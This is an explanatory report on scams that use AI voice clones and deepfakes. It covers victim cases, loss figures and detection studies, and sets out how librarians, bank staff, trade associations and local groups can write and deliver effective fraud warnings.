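# Trusted community intermediaries as a defense against AI-enabled deception

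## What AI-enabled deception is and who the trusted intermediaries are

AI-enabled deception means misleading people for money, access or influence, using text, audio, images or video made or personalised with AI. Examples include a fraudulent email written by a chatbot, an advertisement that falsely shows a real doctor selling a cream, and a phone call in a copy of a relative's voice. AI-made video or audio that imitates a real person is called a deepfake, and an audio deepfake is called a voice clone.

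Trusted intermediaries are people and organizations, such as librarians, bank tellers, trade associations and newsletters, that others already rely on for some other reason and that stand between a person and a possible deceiver. Their role in defending against deception has grown because the usual advice, to look and listen for the deceiver's mistakes, is becoming less effective.

### A cloned voice, from first call to payment

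Sharon Brightwell, who lives near Tampa, Florida, lost $15,000 to an impersonation scam, in which a criminal poses as a known person, company or authority. The AI Incident Database's *Sharon Brightwell* entry dates the loss to 9 July 2025. It was also authorised payment fraud, because the criminals tricked her into handing over the money herself. The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* and FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter* describe how the scam unfolded.

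1. Brightwell answered the phone and heard her daughter, April Munroe, sobbing that she had hit a pregnant woman while texting at the wheel. The Independent has the call appearing to come from Munroe's own number; in FOX 13's version the caller explained a strange number by saying that the authorities had taken her phone. Either way, Brightwell could have hung up and dialled the number she already had for Munroe. That is a second-channel check: confirming a request through a contact route obtained independently of the request. Munroe's son was in the house and could have made the call, but he was as frightened as his grandmother.
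2. A man came on the line as Munroe's lawyer and demanded $15,000 in cash for bail. The real public defender's office or the county jail, reached through a directory, could have told Brightwell whether anyone there had heard of her daughter.
3. The man told her to keep the reason from her bank, or her daughter's credit would suffer. She withdrew the cash. The teller was the first outsider in a position to notice something odd, and the caller had prepared her for that conversation.
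4. A driver came to the house and took the money away in a box. If he was a hired courier and no accomplice, he was the last person who could have asked a question.
5. Another caller, posing as a relative of the injured woman, said that the unborn baby had died and demanded $30,000. Brightwell never paid it. Munroe had texted her son on her lunch break, and he realised that his mother was safe.

A library talk or newsletter item about this kind of call, long before the phone rang, might have helped Brightwell recognize the story. Her family now recommends that relatives agree on a code word. Detectives have not publicly confirmed that the callers used AI. The main evidence that they did is Brightwell's certainty that she recognized her daughter's cry, but a good human mimic might also have convinced her.

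In May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro, a California mother, answered a call from a local number and heard what she believed was her daughter having a panic attack. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel was holding her daughter, according to Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026). Retirement Living, a consumer site for older people, reports that she spent about five and a half hours driving between retailers to send money to Mexico. She lost $5,400, according to WTKG's *AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax* (2026). Staff at each shop could have asked her who the money was for.

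### What AI has changed

The story these callers tell is older than the tools. According to the summary in CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned families in November 2026 about callers who demand secrecy and fast payment by wire, cryptocurrency, payment app or gift card. These tactics don't require AI, but AI has changed the cost of running such a fraud and how good it looks and sounds.

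Cloning a voice is now cheap. *Scamplified* (Winters, 2025), a report for the Consumer Federation of America, found subscriptions from about $5 a month for tools that need only a few seconds of audio, which a criminal can take from a social media post. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, who runs the voice-security company Pindrop, says in AARP's *AI Makes It Next to Impossible to Detect Scams* that the same job took 20 hours of recordings eight years ago. He sells protection against such calls, so his figures deserve some caution. Pindrop's staff had also been listening in on a West African scam call center for years, and in 2024 they heard AI-generated voices replace the twelve employees whose voices they knew.

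Personalisation used to take research and time. Winters asked ChatGPT for fraudulent texts requesting a bitcoin transfer and soon had 30 of them, addressed to common names in American cities and mentioning real hospitals there. Expanding the batch to 100 was easy. The companies have replaced their models since that test, but data brokers, firms that trade in personal details, still sell the information needed to tailor a message. Fraudulent messages are also better written. Columbia University researchers estimated in 2025 that AI tools write about half of all spam email. Such text rarely contains the spelling mistakes and clumsy grammar that fraud advice has taught people to look for, so an intermediary who still teaches people to rely on those signs may do harm.

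Criminals can also imitate someone live. Programs such as DeepFaceLive change a person's face during a video call and need little more than a standard webcam. *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (Ferraro, 2026), by a former adviser to the US Secretary of Homeland Security, recounts the best-known loss. In a case that came to light in early 2024, an employee of the British engineering firm Arup joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and others, then sent the equivalent of $25.6 million in fifteen transactions. Asking to see a caller's face is now a much less reliable way to check who they are.

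### How well people recognise a fake

Experiments suggest that victims like Brightwell are not unusually gullible. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a clone and the original speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic* (Lavan et al., 2025) found that listeners judged 58% of clones to be human, against 62% of real recordings. People do worse with faces. *Training Human Super-Recognizers' Detection and Discrimination of AI-Generated Faces* (Gray et al., 2025) reported that people of ordinary ability identified 31% of AI-generated faces, and people with exceptional memory for faces 41%. Five minutes of training on typical flaws raised these figures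 to 51% and 64%, so ordinary viewers still did only about as well as guessing. The participants in these studies were calm, dealt with strangers and knew that some of the material was fake. A parent who gets a scam call has none of those advantages, and a marketing professor interviewed in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) says that a familiar voice in itself lowers people's defenses.

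### The scale of the losses

The latest official figures come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center, where the FBI collects reports of online crime from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893,346,472. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing. Investment fraud dominates:

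| Type of fraud, complaints mentioning AI | Complaints | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Business email compromise (fake payment instructions to firms) | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million |
| Romance and family emergency | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million |
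| All complaints mentioning AI, including types not shown | 22,364 | $893.3 million |

Calls like the one to Brightwell account for just over $5 million of this. In 2025 the helpline of AARP, the American membership organisation for people over 50, also logged far fewer scams in which the impostor posed as family (700) than business and government impostor scams (20,400). Warnings about a grandchild's cloned voice are the most vivid, but an intermediary who gives only those will miss the scams that cause most of the losses. Older people need particular attention, since those over 60 filed 14% of the AI complaints and suffered 39% of the losses.

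These counts miss a great deal, partly because many victims never report. In *The AI Deception Machine*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Winters (2026) puts the true cost of online scams at 7 to 25 times the reported sum. The Consumer Federation's estimate for AI-enabled fraud alone, reposted in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), is $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. These estimates adjust for victims who don't report, but not for those who report without realising that AI played a part. The FBI believes there are many such victims, because investment fraud as a whole cost over $8 billion and complaints mentioning AI made up only $632 million of that. Some of the difference comes from frauds that involved no AI, so it gives only an upper limit on the unrecognised share.

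Some scams are also wrongly counted as AI-enabled. A victim may suspect a clone where there was none, or may mention AI only because the fake investment promised AI-driven trading. Relying on victims' reports also makes trends hard to read. Microsoft researchers analysed 531,000 fraud reports from AARP and the Better Business Bureau and found that scams victims identified as AI-enabled rose 20-fold from 2023 to 2025. Part of that rise must come from victims learning to label scams as AI-enabled.

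### Deception for money and deception for influence

Most measurements of AI-enabled deception concern stolen money, because victims know how much they lost and when, and have good reason to report it. Deception to gain access sometimes leaves similar evidence. The FBI, for example, describes job applicants who use faked voices in online interviews, apparently to get into a company's network. Deception for influence aims to change what people believe or how they vote, for example with an invented recording of a candidate or a false report about a school closure. People seldom notice that a falsehood has changed their opinion, and nobody reports it, so researchers rely on surveys and experiments. The better ones measure discernment, the ability to tell true from false, separately from general distrust, because a library that persuades its visitors to distrust all news has not helped them.

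Ferraro draws a second distinction, independent of the first. In what he calls "broadcast falsity", the deceiver sends one fake to a wide audience. David Amron, a surgeon in Beverly Hills, found a deepfake of himself on Facebook selling a $50 cream, and some of his patients bought the cream. Because everyone saw the same video, a single public correction could in principle reach them all. A fake call to one grandmother leaves nothing in public to correct, so help has to come from whoever is near her at the time.

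### The intermediaries and their five jobs

An intermediary's usefulness rests on a relationship that existed before the fraud. Ferraro told the senators that public education should go through "trusted community channels", among them senior centers, pharmacists and houses of worship. He supports this mainly with examples of popular classes, which is weaker evidence than a fall in losses would be. The work itself divides into five jobs:

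- To warn is to send a message about a specific scam or falsehood now in circulation, telling the receiver what to do.
- To teach is to explain the tricks before people meet them. One method is inoculation, also called prebunking, which presents a manipulation technique in a weakened example together with its refutation.
- To answer is to look at a doubtful message that someone brings in and help that person to judge it.
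- To confirm is to establish that a person, organisation or file is what it claims to be. For people this usually means a second-channel check. For files it can mean reading provenance, a record of where a file came from and how it changed, which the Content Credentials standard attaches as signed data.
- To interrupt is to question or delay a payment that is already under way.

No single body is good at all five. A public library has staff who check sources for a living and will help anyone who walks in, so it is well suited to teaching and answering questions. A trade association, which represents the firms of one industry, may hear of the same fraud from several members and can warn the rest. The American Bankers Association, for example, sent its head of fraud policy to the Senate Special Committee on Aging's hearing *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), where Del Mastro testified, and its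 foundation and the FBI have published a guide to deepfake scams. A professional network connects individuals in one occupation, such as accountants or school administrators, who can ask one another whether an odd request is normal.

A newsletter reaches regular readers quickly and in a familiar tone, but its writers get little response. Bank tellers and cashiers selling gift cards see the payment itself, so they are in the best position to interrupt it. Members of a local group, such as a congregation, a tenants' association or a sports club, know each other well enough to notice when someone is frightened or secretive. That closeness also makes affinity fraud possible, in which a swindler spreads a scheme through a community by exploiting its members' trust in one another.

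Each of these defenses is a layer that catches some of what the others miss. Detection software, which estimates from the content or the behaviour around it whether something is fake or fraudulent, is another layer. If a family code word and bank tellers would each stop half of cloned-voice frauds on their own, the two together would stop three quarters, but only if their failures were unrelated. Fraudsters work hard to make one failure lead to another. Brightwell's caller gave her a reason to mislead the teller, which weakened the next defense. Her grandson, the nearest person who could have checked the story, had panicked too. A second layer adds most when it depends on someone the caller has not already reached.

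## Choosing who should carry a warning

Before anyone writes a scam warning, someone has to decide who will deliver it. The choice depends mostly on whom the people at risk already believe, who can reach them before they pay, and who knows enough about the scam to be right. A police fraud officer may know the scam well but reach almost nobody, while the organiser of a bowls club sees forty pensioners a week but knows only what she has read. Few candidates do well on all three criteria, so it often makes sense for one body to check the facts and others to pass them on.

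### Whom people already believe

The polling company Ipsos has measured trust in British professions since 1983. *Veracity Index 2025* (2025) reports a November 2025 telephone survey of 1,022 adults, in which 92% trusted nurses to tell the truth, 85% trusted doctors and 82% trusted teachers. The latest score for librarians is from 2023, when 86% of Britons trusted them. They ranked third that year, just behind nurses and airline pilots, according to a summary of the results, *Trust in politicians lowest since Ipsos began record in 1983*.

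The police score much lower. Their score fell from 76% in 2019 to 63% in 2021, according to London Loves Business' *Trust in the police drops for the second year in a row*. It was 51% in 2025, compared with 55% for the clergy, according to Process Engineering's *In engineers we trust*. Only 21% of Britons trusted journalists in 2023. In Ireland the figure was 51% in 2025, according to the trade magazine Adworld, so trust in a local paper may depend heavily on the country.

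The professions people trust also vary by country. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of 31 countries, doctors, scientists and teachers were the most trusted almost everywhere, but the police were among the least trusted professions in Indonesia and South Africa, as were bankers in Hungary and Singapore. *Professions Americans do and don’t trust* (Ipsos, 2026) found that teachers, doctors, scientists and soldiers are the only professions most Americans trust. Republicans trust the police more than Democrats do, while Democrats trust scientists and teachers more. Some people in an American town are therefore less likely to trust a warning that carries only the sheriff's name.

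These surveys are a rough guide because they ask about job titles. People asked about "bankers" may picture an executive, but the person giving the warning would be a cashier whom customers know by name. The surveys don't score professional bodies or relatives. The closest figure for friends and neighbours is general trust in other people. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, found that 78.7% of respondents trusted most people in 2025, down from 82.5% in 2023. To find out whether pensioners in one town believe their bank, an organiser will learn more by asking a dozen of them than from these surveys.

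### Why people ignore advice from those they trust

People may give librarians a high trust score because they think librarians are honest, and still not think of a librarian when a caller tells them their daughter is in jail.

Chanenson, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately*, analysed 405 Reddit posts asking for help with financial scams. They used a language model to sift 637,600 posts, then chose and coded the final set by hand. In 153 of the posts, the main lure was hope, in the form of false jobs, investments, prizes or bargains. The poster quoted in the title had doubts about a supposed recruiter but sent personal details anyway. A warning from even the most trusted person in town would have confirmed those doubts without meeting the poster's need for a job.

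Some people turned to institutions they trusted and got little help. Targets of false debt demands tried to check the demands with government offices, credit bureaus or their banks, and many struggled to get an answer. Police and online platforms told some targets to work it out with the person asking for money. Trust can also lead people into a scam. One woman looked up a retailer's phone number, reached a scammer instead and lost $11,000.

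People don't always listen to warnings from those close to them, either. In 51% of the posts about romance scams, the target would not accept that it was a scam. These posts usually came from a relative or friend who had tried to tell them. One aunt refused to speak to her niece for days.

Chanenson and colleagues cite a 2025 study of migrant workers by Chen, Guo and Wang. Workers who engaged more with scam-prevention messages were no better at assessing the risk, but those who felt less afraid and more confident that they could respond were. A messenger who can calm people and show them what to do may therefore be more useful than one with an impressive title.

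### Who passes the news on

*Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019) reports two field experiments in India that tested whether respected people are also the best at spreading information. The first covered 213 villages in Karnataka. The researchers asked up to 15 households in each village whom to tell if everyone should hear about an event or a new loan, and who the respected elders were. They then told three or five households per village about a promotion in which anyone who rang a free number would win cash or a mobile phone. In a third of the villages they told random households, in a third they told elders, and in a third they told "gossips", the people neighbours had named as good at spreading news. They used the number of households that rang to measure how far the news had travelled.

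Because a free prize is a trivial matter, the researchers also ran a test with childhood vaccination in 521 villages in Haryana. Depending on the village, they asked 17 households who is good at spreading news, whose advice people trust and follow, or who is both. The six people with the most nominations became ambassadors. In a fourth group of villages, the ambassadors were the heads of six random households. For a year, the ambassadors received a monthly text and call reminding them of the next vaccination camp.

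| Who received the news first | Karnataka: calls per village | Haryana: children vaccinated per monthly camp |
|---|---|---|
| Random households | 8.1 | 18.1 |
| People named as good at spreading news | 11.7 | 23.0 |
| Respected elders | 6.9 | not tested |
| People named as trusted | not tested | about 19.9 |
| People named as both | not tested | about 20.5 |

The researchers found no statistically significant advantage for respected and trusted people over random households. This is striking in Haryana, where the question was specifically about people whose advice others follow. But the estimates are imprecise, and the trusted ambassadors may have done as well as the gossips.

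Neither trial shows for certain that gossips did better. In Karnataka, chance alone would produce a gap this large between gossips and random households about one time in five. Some of the random households were themselves gossips, which blurred the comparison. Villages where at least one gossip heard the news made 65% more calls than villages where none did, a difference that chance alone would produce only about one time in 25 (p = 0.04). The Haryana result is right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), but the gain held steady for the whole year.

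In some of the Haryana villages, the project also texted reminders to a third or two thirds of the families who had been to a camp before. That was an average of 34 or 68 families per village, all with a young child, but Banerjee and colleagues found no detectable increase in vaccinations. Six talkative people appear to have raised vaccinations more than the texts did. This should worry a bank that thinks it has warned its customers because it emailed all of them.

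Why would villagers know who spreads news well, when nearly half of them could not guess whether two of their neighbours were in touch? Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people simply notice whose news keeps reaching them. They measure a person's reach with diffusion centrality, the expected number of times that others will hear a piece of news that starts with that person. If w is a table showing the probability that each person tells each other person, and the news circulates for T rounds, then

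diffusion centrality = (w + w² + … + wᵀ) · 1,

where multiplying by 1, a column of ones, adds up the listeners. Suppose that everyone passes news to each contact half of the time. Ann has ten friends who talk to nobody else, so five people on average hear her news. Bea has only four friends, but each of them talks to five other people. Two friends hear her news in the first round, and in the second round it is heard five more times, for a total of seven. Bea is the better choice, although Ann is more popular. The researchers proved that if people keep talking for long enough, simply counting whose news they hear will lead everyone to the right ranking.

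Neither trial concerned fraud. A prize or a vaccination camp gives people something to go to, whereas they have to remember a scam warning until a call that may never come. Villages of about 200 households are also easier to canvass than a suburb. Still, the method takes only one question and an afternoon. Some nominees will decline, as about 18% did in Haryana, so it helps to list a few spares. Cruder methods may also work. In one Karnataka village, a participant put up posters and 106 calls came in, compared with a median of three. The researchers excluded that village because they were studying word of mouth, but a town has no such reason to rule out posters.

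### Whose word people accept

Gossips are good at passing news on, but they aren't chosen for accuracy. Public health experiments show the value of a messenger who knows the subject. In *Effect of Physician-Delivered COVID-19 Public Health Messages and Messages Acknowledging Racial Inequity*, a randomised trial with 18,223 Black and white American adults, messages from physicians increased knowledge of COVID-19 and led people to seek more information and protect themselves more. Tailoring the messages to particular communities made no difference to knowledge or behaviour.

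Another randomised trial, *The Effect of Racial Concordance on Patient Trust in Online Videos*, varied the speaker in videos about prostate cancer. Black and white viewers both trusted physicians more than patients, and Black viewers trusted the information more when the speaker was Black. The trial measured trust but not whether viewers later went for screening. In *Evaluation of online videos to engage viewers and support decision-making*, a study of COVID-19 vaccination videos, viewers of the same race or ethnicity as the physician had 1.89 times the odds of watching to the end.

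People seem to pay more attention to a familiar sort of speaker and to trust them more, but there is less evidence that this changes what they do. When a warning is urgent, it makes sense to send the expert's version at once and look for a better-matched speaker for the next one.

The experts on fraud are the people who see cases, such as a bank's fraud desk, the police, or a trade association that several members have called in the same week. Doctors and pharmacists can hand out a warning, but a high trust score doesn't qualify a doctor to write it, because doctors have no special knowledge of voice clones. A talkative neighbour should receive a short text to forward, because a story changes as people retell it from memory.

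### Job seekers and migrants

Some people avoid the organizations that know most about fraud. In the Reddit posts, people threatened by a supposed drug cartel were often reluctant to go to the police, typically because the scammer had found them through an escort site. People with criminal records hesitated to seek formal help, and fear made them quicker to respond to false legal demands. Immigrant families struggled to read and contest letters in English.

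Chanenson and colleagues suggest that where people find the police, government or banks unreliable, checking through community organisations may work better than checking through authorities for job seekers and others lured by hope. They propose this to designers but did not test it, and their evidence comes only from people who chose to ask strangers on an English-language website. But the proposal fits what the posts show about who avoids officials, and a food bank or job club has the practical advantage of seeing people while they are looking for work.

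The posts also show that people often ask late. In 186 of them, the scam had already done some harm, and in only 75 the target was still deciding whether to engage. An adviser who waits for questions will mostly meet people who have already paid or handed over personal details.

Evidence on migrants is thinner. *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants* (Oluwasanya, 2026) asked 31 professionals ten questions about scams; 97% of them were from Nigeria, and most now live in Britain or the United States. Trust in the police had almost no relation to vulnerability in one statistical model (p = 0.78) and was weakly associated with lower vulnerability in the other (p = 0.07). People who put more effort into checking suspicious messages had much lower vulnerability scores.

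That last result is partly circular. Oluwasanya built the vulnerability score from four answers, one of which was how much effort people put into checking, so more checking lowers the score by definition. The finding on trust in the police doesn't have this flaw, but it comes from a model of just 25 people, all educated and reached through LinkedIn and WhatsApp, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect. An organiser can conclude at most that confidence in the police is a poor substitute for the habit of checking. Oluwasanya recommends training informal community groups to give first-line support. This is sensible for people who already get much of their news from these groups, although the same closeness can help a swindler.

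### People whom no group reaches

All of these methods assume that the people at risk belong to some group. Evidence on repeat victims suggests that many are lonely and that ordinary company may not protect them.

DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, surveyed people whose payments to mail scammers had been intercepted by the US Postal Inspection Service. Removing duplicates cut the list from 16,903 usable addresses to 2,857, so the average household had sent about six payments in 17 months. The analysis covered 823 people aged 60 or over, who had an average age of 78 and reported an average of 7.6 frauds in the previous year.

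Loneliness was among the strongest predictors of fraud. On a three-point scale of how often people felt left out, isolated or short of companionship, each step up was associated with 46% more frauds. People who could not find $2,000 in an emergency reported 30% more than those who could. Neither living with others nor frequent contact with friends and family made a difference. People who asked someone they trusted for financial advice reported no less fraud, and in one version of the analysis they reported slightly more.

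Company may still protect people from fraud. The survey questioned only people who had already fallen for a scam, so it can't show who avoids fraud altogether. It also questioned them only once, and repeated fraud may itself make people lonely or send them to relatives for advice. But the findings weaken the assumption that warning the family will protect the grandmother. DeLiema and colleagues suggest that this may fail because scammers tell victims to keep the matter secret, and because victims are sometimes introduced to the scam by people they trust. Loneliness can also outweigh knowledge. One Reddit poster's father knew that the younger woman he was sending money to was probably a scammer, but he kept sending it because there was a small chance that she was real.

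So someone must go to isolated people, since they won't come to a library talk. Respondents went online little, and 84.5% of completed questionnaires came back on paper, so an email newsletter would miss many of them. A letter may do better, although the survey included only people who answer their post. DeLiema and colleagues also found that people who bought both scratch cards and lottery tickets reported about 50% more frauds than those who bought neither, and they propose fraud education in the shops that sell them. They didn't test this, but a shopkeeper may be the only person who speaks to some of these customers all week. Home-care workers and meal-delivery drivers have the same advantage, and their repeat visits give people another chance to mention a strange call.

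### One town and one trade

Imagine a town of 12,000 where three people over 70 have had calls in a fortnight from a grandchild's cloned voice asking for bail money. The obvious choices are the mayor, the police and the monthly paper. The mayor has status, which counted for nothing in Karnataka. About half the town may doubt the police, and the next issue of the paper is three weeks away. A better plan would run like this:

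1. The bank's fraud officer and a police officer agree on what happened, and one of them takes responsibility for the facts.
2. The library puts its name on the warning beside the bank's and gives out its own number for questions. People believe librarians, and the library is open on Saturdays when the branch is not.
3. A volunteer asks 15 to 20 older residents, from different streets and clubs, who tells everyone the news. The six people named most often get the text that day, and each promises to pass it on.
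4. The pharmacy, the home-care agency and the shops that sell lottery tickets receive printed copies, with a request to mention the calls to customers who live alone.
5. A week later the volunteer rings twenty residents and asks whether they have heard the warning and from whom. The organisers drop any route that nobody mentions.

The process is most likely to fail at the third step, where a busy organiser saves an hour by choosing the six people personally. The six will then be the organiser's friends, who probably all know each other and reach the same forty households.

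Suppose two of a county's roofing firms have had a call in the voice of a supplier's account manager, giving new bank details for the next invoice. Fake payment instructions are rarer than scams on individuals but cause much larger losses, averaging about $224,000 in the FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025.

The roofers' trade association is best placed to write the warning, because it has heard from both firms and can check with the real supplier. But its members are the owners, and the person about to change the bank details is a bookkeeper, often a part-timer who does the accounts for several firms and has never read the association's magazine. The association should therefore send the warning straight to the bookkeepers, and ask the supplier's counter staff to mention it to every roofer who comes in for materials that week. Subcontractors outside the association, some of them migrants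 who avoid officials, may hear it sooner through a church or community group that translates it. If the association has only the owners' addresses, it needs to collect the bookkeepers' phone numbers before the next scam.

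## Writing and sending a warning

Even the best messenger needs accurate information to pass on while the scam is still active. Someone has to collect reports, confirm that they fit a pattern, remove personal details, write the warning, send it, correct it if it proves wrong, and withdraw it when the scam has passed. The roofers' association with two reports of a fake account manager is a useful example because it is small and nobody there does this work for a living.

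### Collecting reports and confirming the pattern

The association needs each member to report when the call came, who the caller claimed to be, what the caller wanted, where the money was supposed to go, and whether anyone paid. Whoever takes the report should write down the caller's own phrases, because another bookkeeper will recognise those more easily than a summary.

Two members who report a suspicious call may both be repeating a story from the same online group, so the association should ask each of them whether their own firm received the call. It should then ring the real supplier on the number printed on an old invoice and ask whether it has changed banks. Suppliers sometimes do, and a hasty warning would hold up genuine payments.

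A single report is enough reason to ask the other members a question ("Has anyone else had a call like this?"), which takes little effort and makes no claim. Two independent reports, or one report of a call that the supplier has confirmed was fake, are enough for a warning. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, since a warning sent a week late may miss the scam, but members who receive a wrong one learn to ignore the next. Nobody has to establish whether the voice was a clone or a human mimic, because the advice is the same.

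Organisers can also use reports to correct a wrong idea of who is at risk. In 2025 the police in Shiga Prefecture, Japan, recorded 176 frauds in which the caller posed as someone the victim should obey or help. In all but one, the criminals posed as police officers. Nearly half of the victims were under 40, so a warning sent only to pensioners would have missed many of them.

Large industries pool reports through sector information-sharing centres, permanent offices that collect details of attacks from competing firms and send the combined results to all of them. UK Finance, the trade association for more than 300 British banks and finance firms, runs one. According to its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records through the centre in 2025, with associated savings of £4.9 million. Those savings were about £5 a record, and less than 0.5% of the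 £1.28 billion that criminals stole through payment fraud that year. The centre also returned 2.77 million stolen card numbers to the banks that had issued them. In a separate test with one large online platform, shared intelligence raised the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%.

Much of this material goes into banks' computer systems, which can block a card number automatically. The roofers have no such system, so their reports are useful only if people read them and remember the story. They can still label their notices as many of the bigger centres do, using the Traffic Light Protocol to show who may see each one. Red limits a notice to the named recipients, amber to the recipient's organisation and its clients, and green to the wider sector, while clear lets anyone see it. A member who is unsure whether a notice is confidential will probably not forward it, so a warning meant for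 everyone should carry the words "please pass this on".

### Taking out what identifies people

A fraud report usually concerns at least two innocent people, the target and the person whose name or voice the criminals used. The criminals may also have used a third innocent person's phone number or bank account.

A warning should leave out the target's name and any details that would identify them. In a town of 12,000, "an 81-year-old widow from Oak Street" identifies someone as well as a name does. The warning should also omit the phone number that appeared on the screen, since criminals can display a number that belongs to somebody else, as Sharon Brightwell's caller may have done. Account numbers should go only to the bank and the police, who can act on them, because the account holder may be another victim. Nobody should post a recording of the call, because it would embarrass the target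 and might give criminals more of a real person's voice to copy.

What is left is the story, the request, the payment route, the period and the number of cases. Members need no more than that.

### What a warning should contain

In the FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), a committee of researchers, companies and US government agencies reviewed the evidence on how to word warnings. The committee found few direct tests of scam warnings, so it drew on research on health messages and product labels. It also listed several obstacles to effective warnings. In one survey of 2,000 adults, 83% thought other people were more likely than they were to fall for a scam. People forget warnings within weeks, and strong emotion makes it harder to recall and use them.

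The last obstacle may matter most. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020) cites a Japanese police survey in which 70.7% of scam victims had known about the trick beforehand, and 67.4% said the possibility of a scam had not crossed their minds at the time.

To see how both could be true, they ran an online experiment and analysed the answers of 162 people. Participants first read short descriptions of psychological effects. For some participants, these included an invented "black background effect", with a caution that con artists use white letters on black to make readers gullible. Everyone then saw an advert for bottled water in white letters on black. Some read it carefully, while others had to do sums at the same time.

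Among the careful readers, those who had seen the caution rated the advertiser as more manipulative than those who had not (5.0 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale). Among people doing sums, the caution made almost no difference (4.5 against 4.4). Yet 96% of the people who had read it could later pick the effect out of a list, so the people doing sums knew the warning but failed to use it. Doing sums while reading a bottled water ad is different from fearing that your daughter is in jail, but a frightened parent probably has even less attention to spare.

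So a warning has to connect with something that will happen during the call. It needs four parts:

- the trick, described as the listener will experience it;
- the moment to stop, which should be something the caller will say or ask for;
- one action;
- one contact that the reader finds independently of the call.

The FTC committee recommends writing warnings in plain, concrete language, because people recall words better when they can picture them. It also advises stating what is true, such as that the government never asks for gift cards, and not repeating the scammer's claim, because in one experiment older adults came to remember a repeated falsehood as fact. Fear does not seem to help. In an AARP study, telling people to imagine a man in a black ski mask at the door whenever a telemarketer rang did not stop them responding to a fraudulent offer. People who had worked out their own plan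 for ending such a call resisted better.

### A bad warning and a better one

Suppose the town where three older residents have had calls from a "grandchild" needs a notice. Many organisations would write something like this:

> **Fraud alert: AI voice cloning**
>
> Criminal gangs are targeting older people by using AI to clone the voices of their loved ones. An 81-year-old widow from Oak Street has just lost her savings. Listen for robotic tones and unnatural pauses, never share personal information, set your social media accounts to private, and report anything suspicious to the authorities. For more information, call the helpline on 555 0142.

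This notice sounds responsible, but almost none of it would help someone with a sobbing voice on the line. The heading names a technology, but the person who answers the phone will hear what sounds like her grandson and have no reason to think of software. The words "the elderly" and "victim" let readers assume the notice is about someone frailer. The advice to listen for robotic tones is harmful because a smooth voice clone will seem genuine to anyone who follows it. The notice gives five instructions but doesn't say when to follow any of them. It also reveals the widow's identity to her neighbours.

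A better version might read:

> **If "your grandchild" rings and needs bail money**
>
> Three people here have had this call since 3 March. The voice can sound exactly right. Then a "lawyer" asks for cash today and wants you to keep it from your family and your bank.
>
> When a caller asks for money and secrecy, hang up and ring your grandchild yourself.
>
> Numbers I already have for my grandchild and their parents: ____________
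>
> A real lawyer will wait while you check.
>
> *Warning 4, 14 March, from the town library and the bank. Valid until 14 May. Questions? Ask at the library desk. Please pass this on.*

The blank line makes readers plan ahead and take the vital number from their own address book. There is room for the parents because a grandchild at work may not pick up. The printed notice gives no phone number, partly because a criminal could copy the layout and change the digits.

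The instruction applies when someone asks for both money and secrecy, so it also covers scammers who pose as police officers or bank investigators. But it would do little against false job or investment offers, where the scammer doesn't need to demand secrecy.

Good wording alone may not reduce fraud. In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord sent customers over 40 a short message through its online banking site. It described criminals who phoned pretending to be from the bank, the tax office or the police, and told customers to hang up on anyone who asked for a login code and call the bank. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) compared 247 customers who suffered fraud in the six months before or after the message with 1,200 other customers. It tested whether fraud fell among people over 40 relative to younger customers, and whether it differed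 between people just above and just below 40. None of the models showed a significant effect.

The study had so few fraud cases that it could have missed a small benefit. The result is still sobering, because the message contained most of what a warning should, although it opened with two sentences about the importance of the login system. Jensen and colleagues suggest that customers may not have noticed the message. One of the bank's fraud experts also pointed out that it is odd for a bank to tell people to distrust callers who say they are from the bank.

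### Sending it more than once

The best evidence that warnings can change what people do with their money comes from a randomised trial with the US Postal Inspection Service, a law enforcement body. When its inspectors return an intercepted payment, the envelope usually has a yellow "return to sender" sticker and no explanation.

Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, randomly divided the 2,857 addresses on these envelopes into three groups. One group got only the returned envelope. Another got a letter from the inspectors in March 2023, explaining that the household had sent mail to an address under investigation and that criminals had probably added its details to a shared list. The letter also explained how to recognise the next fraud attempt.

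A third group got the same letter and five more items over about seven weeks: a brochure inviting the reader to become a "Fraud Fighter", a flyer introducing the inspectors, a small newspaper with other people's stories and a crossword, a brochure about the criminals, and a thank-you card. All the materials avoided the word "victim", because earlier research suggested that it puts readers on the defensive. The researchers removed addresses that returned mail, which left 2,253. The inspectors then spent four months recording which households sent money to a scammer again.

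| | No warning | One letter | Six mailings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 766 | 763 | 724 |
| Paid a scammer again within four months | 28.6% | 26.2% | 23.5% |
| Long-standing victims who paid exactly once | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.7% |
| Long-standing victims who paid six times or more | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% |

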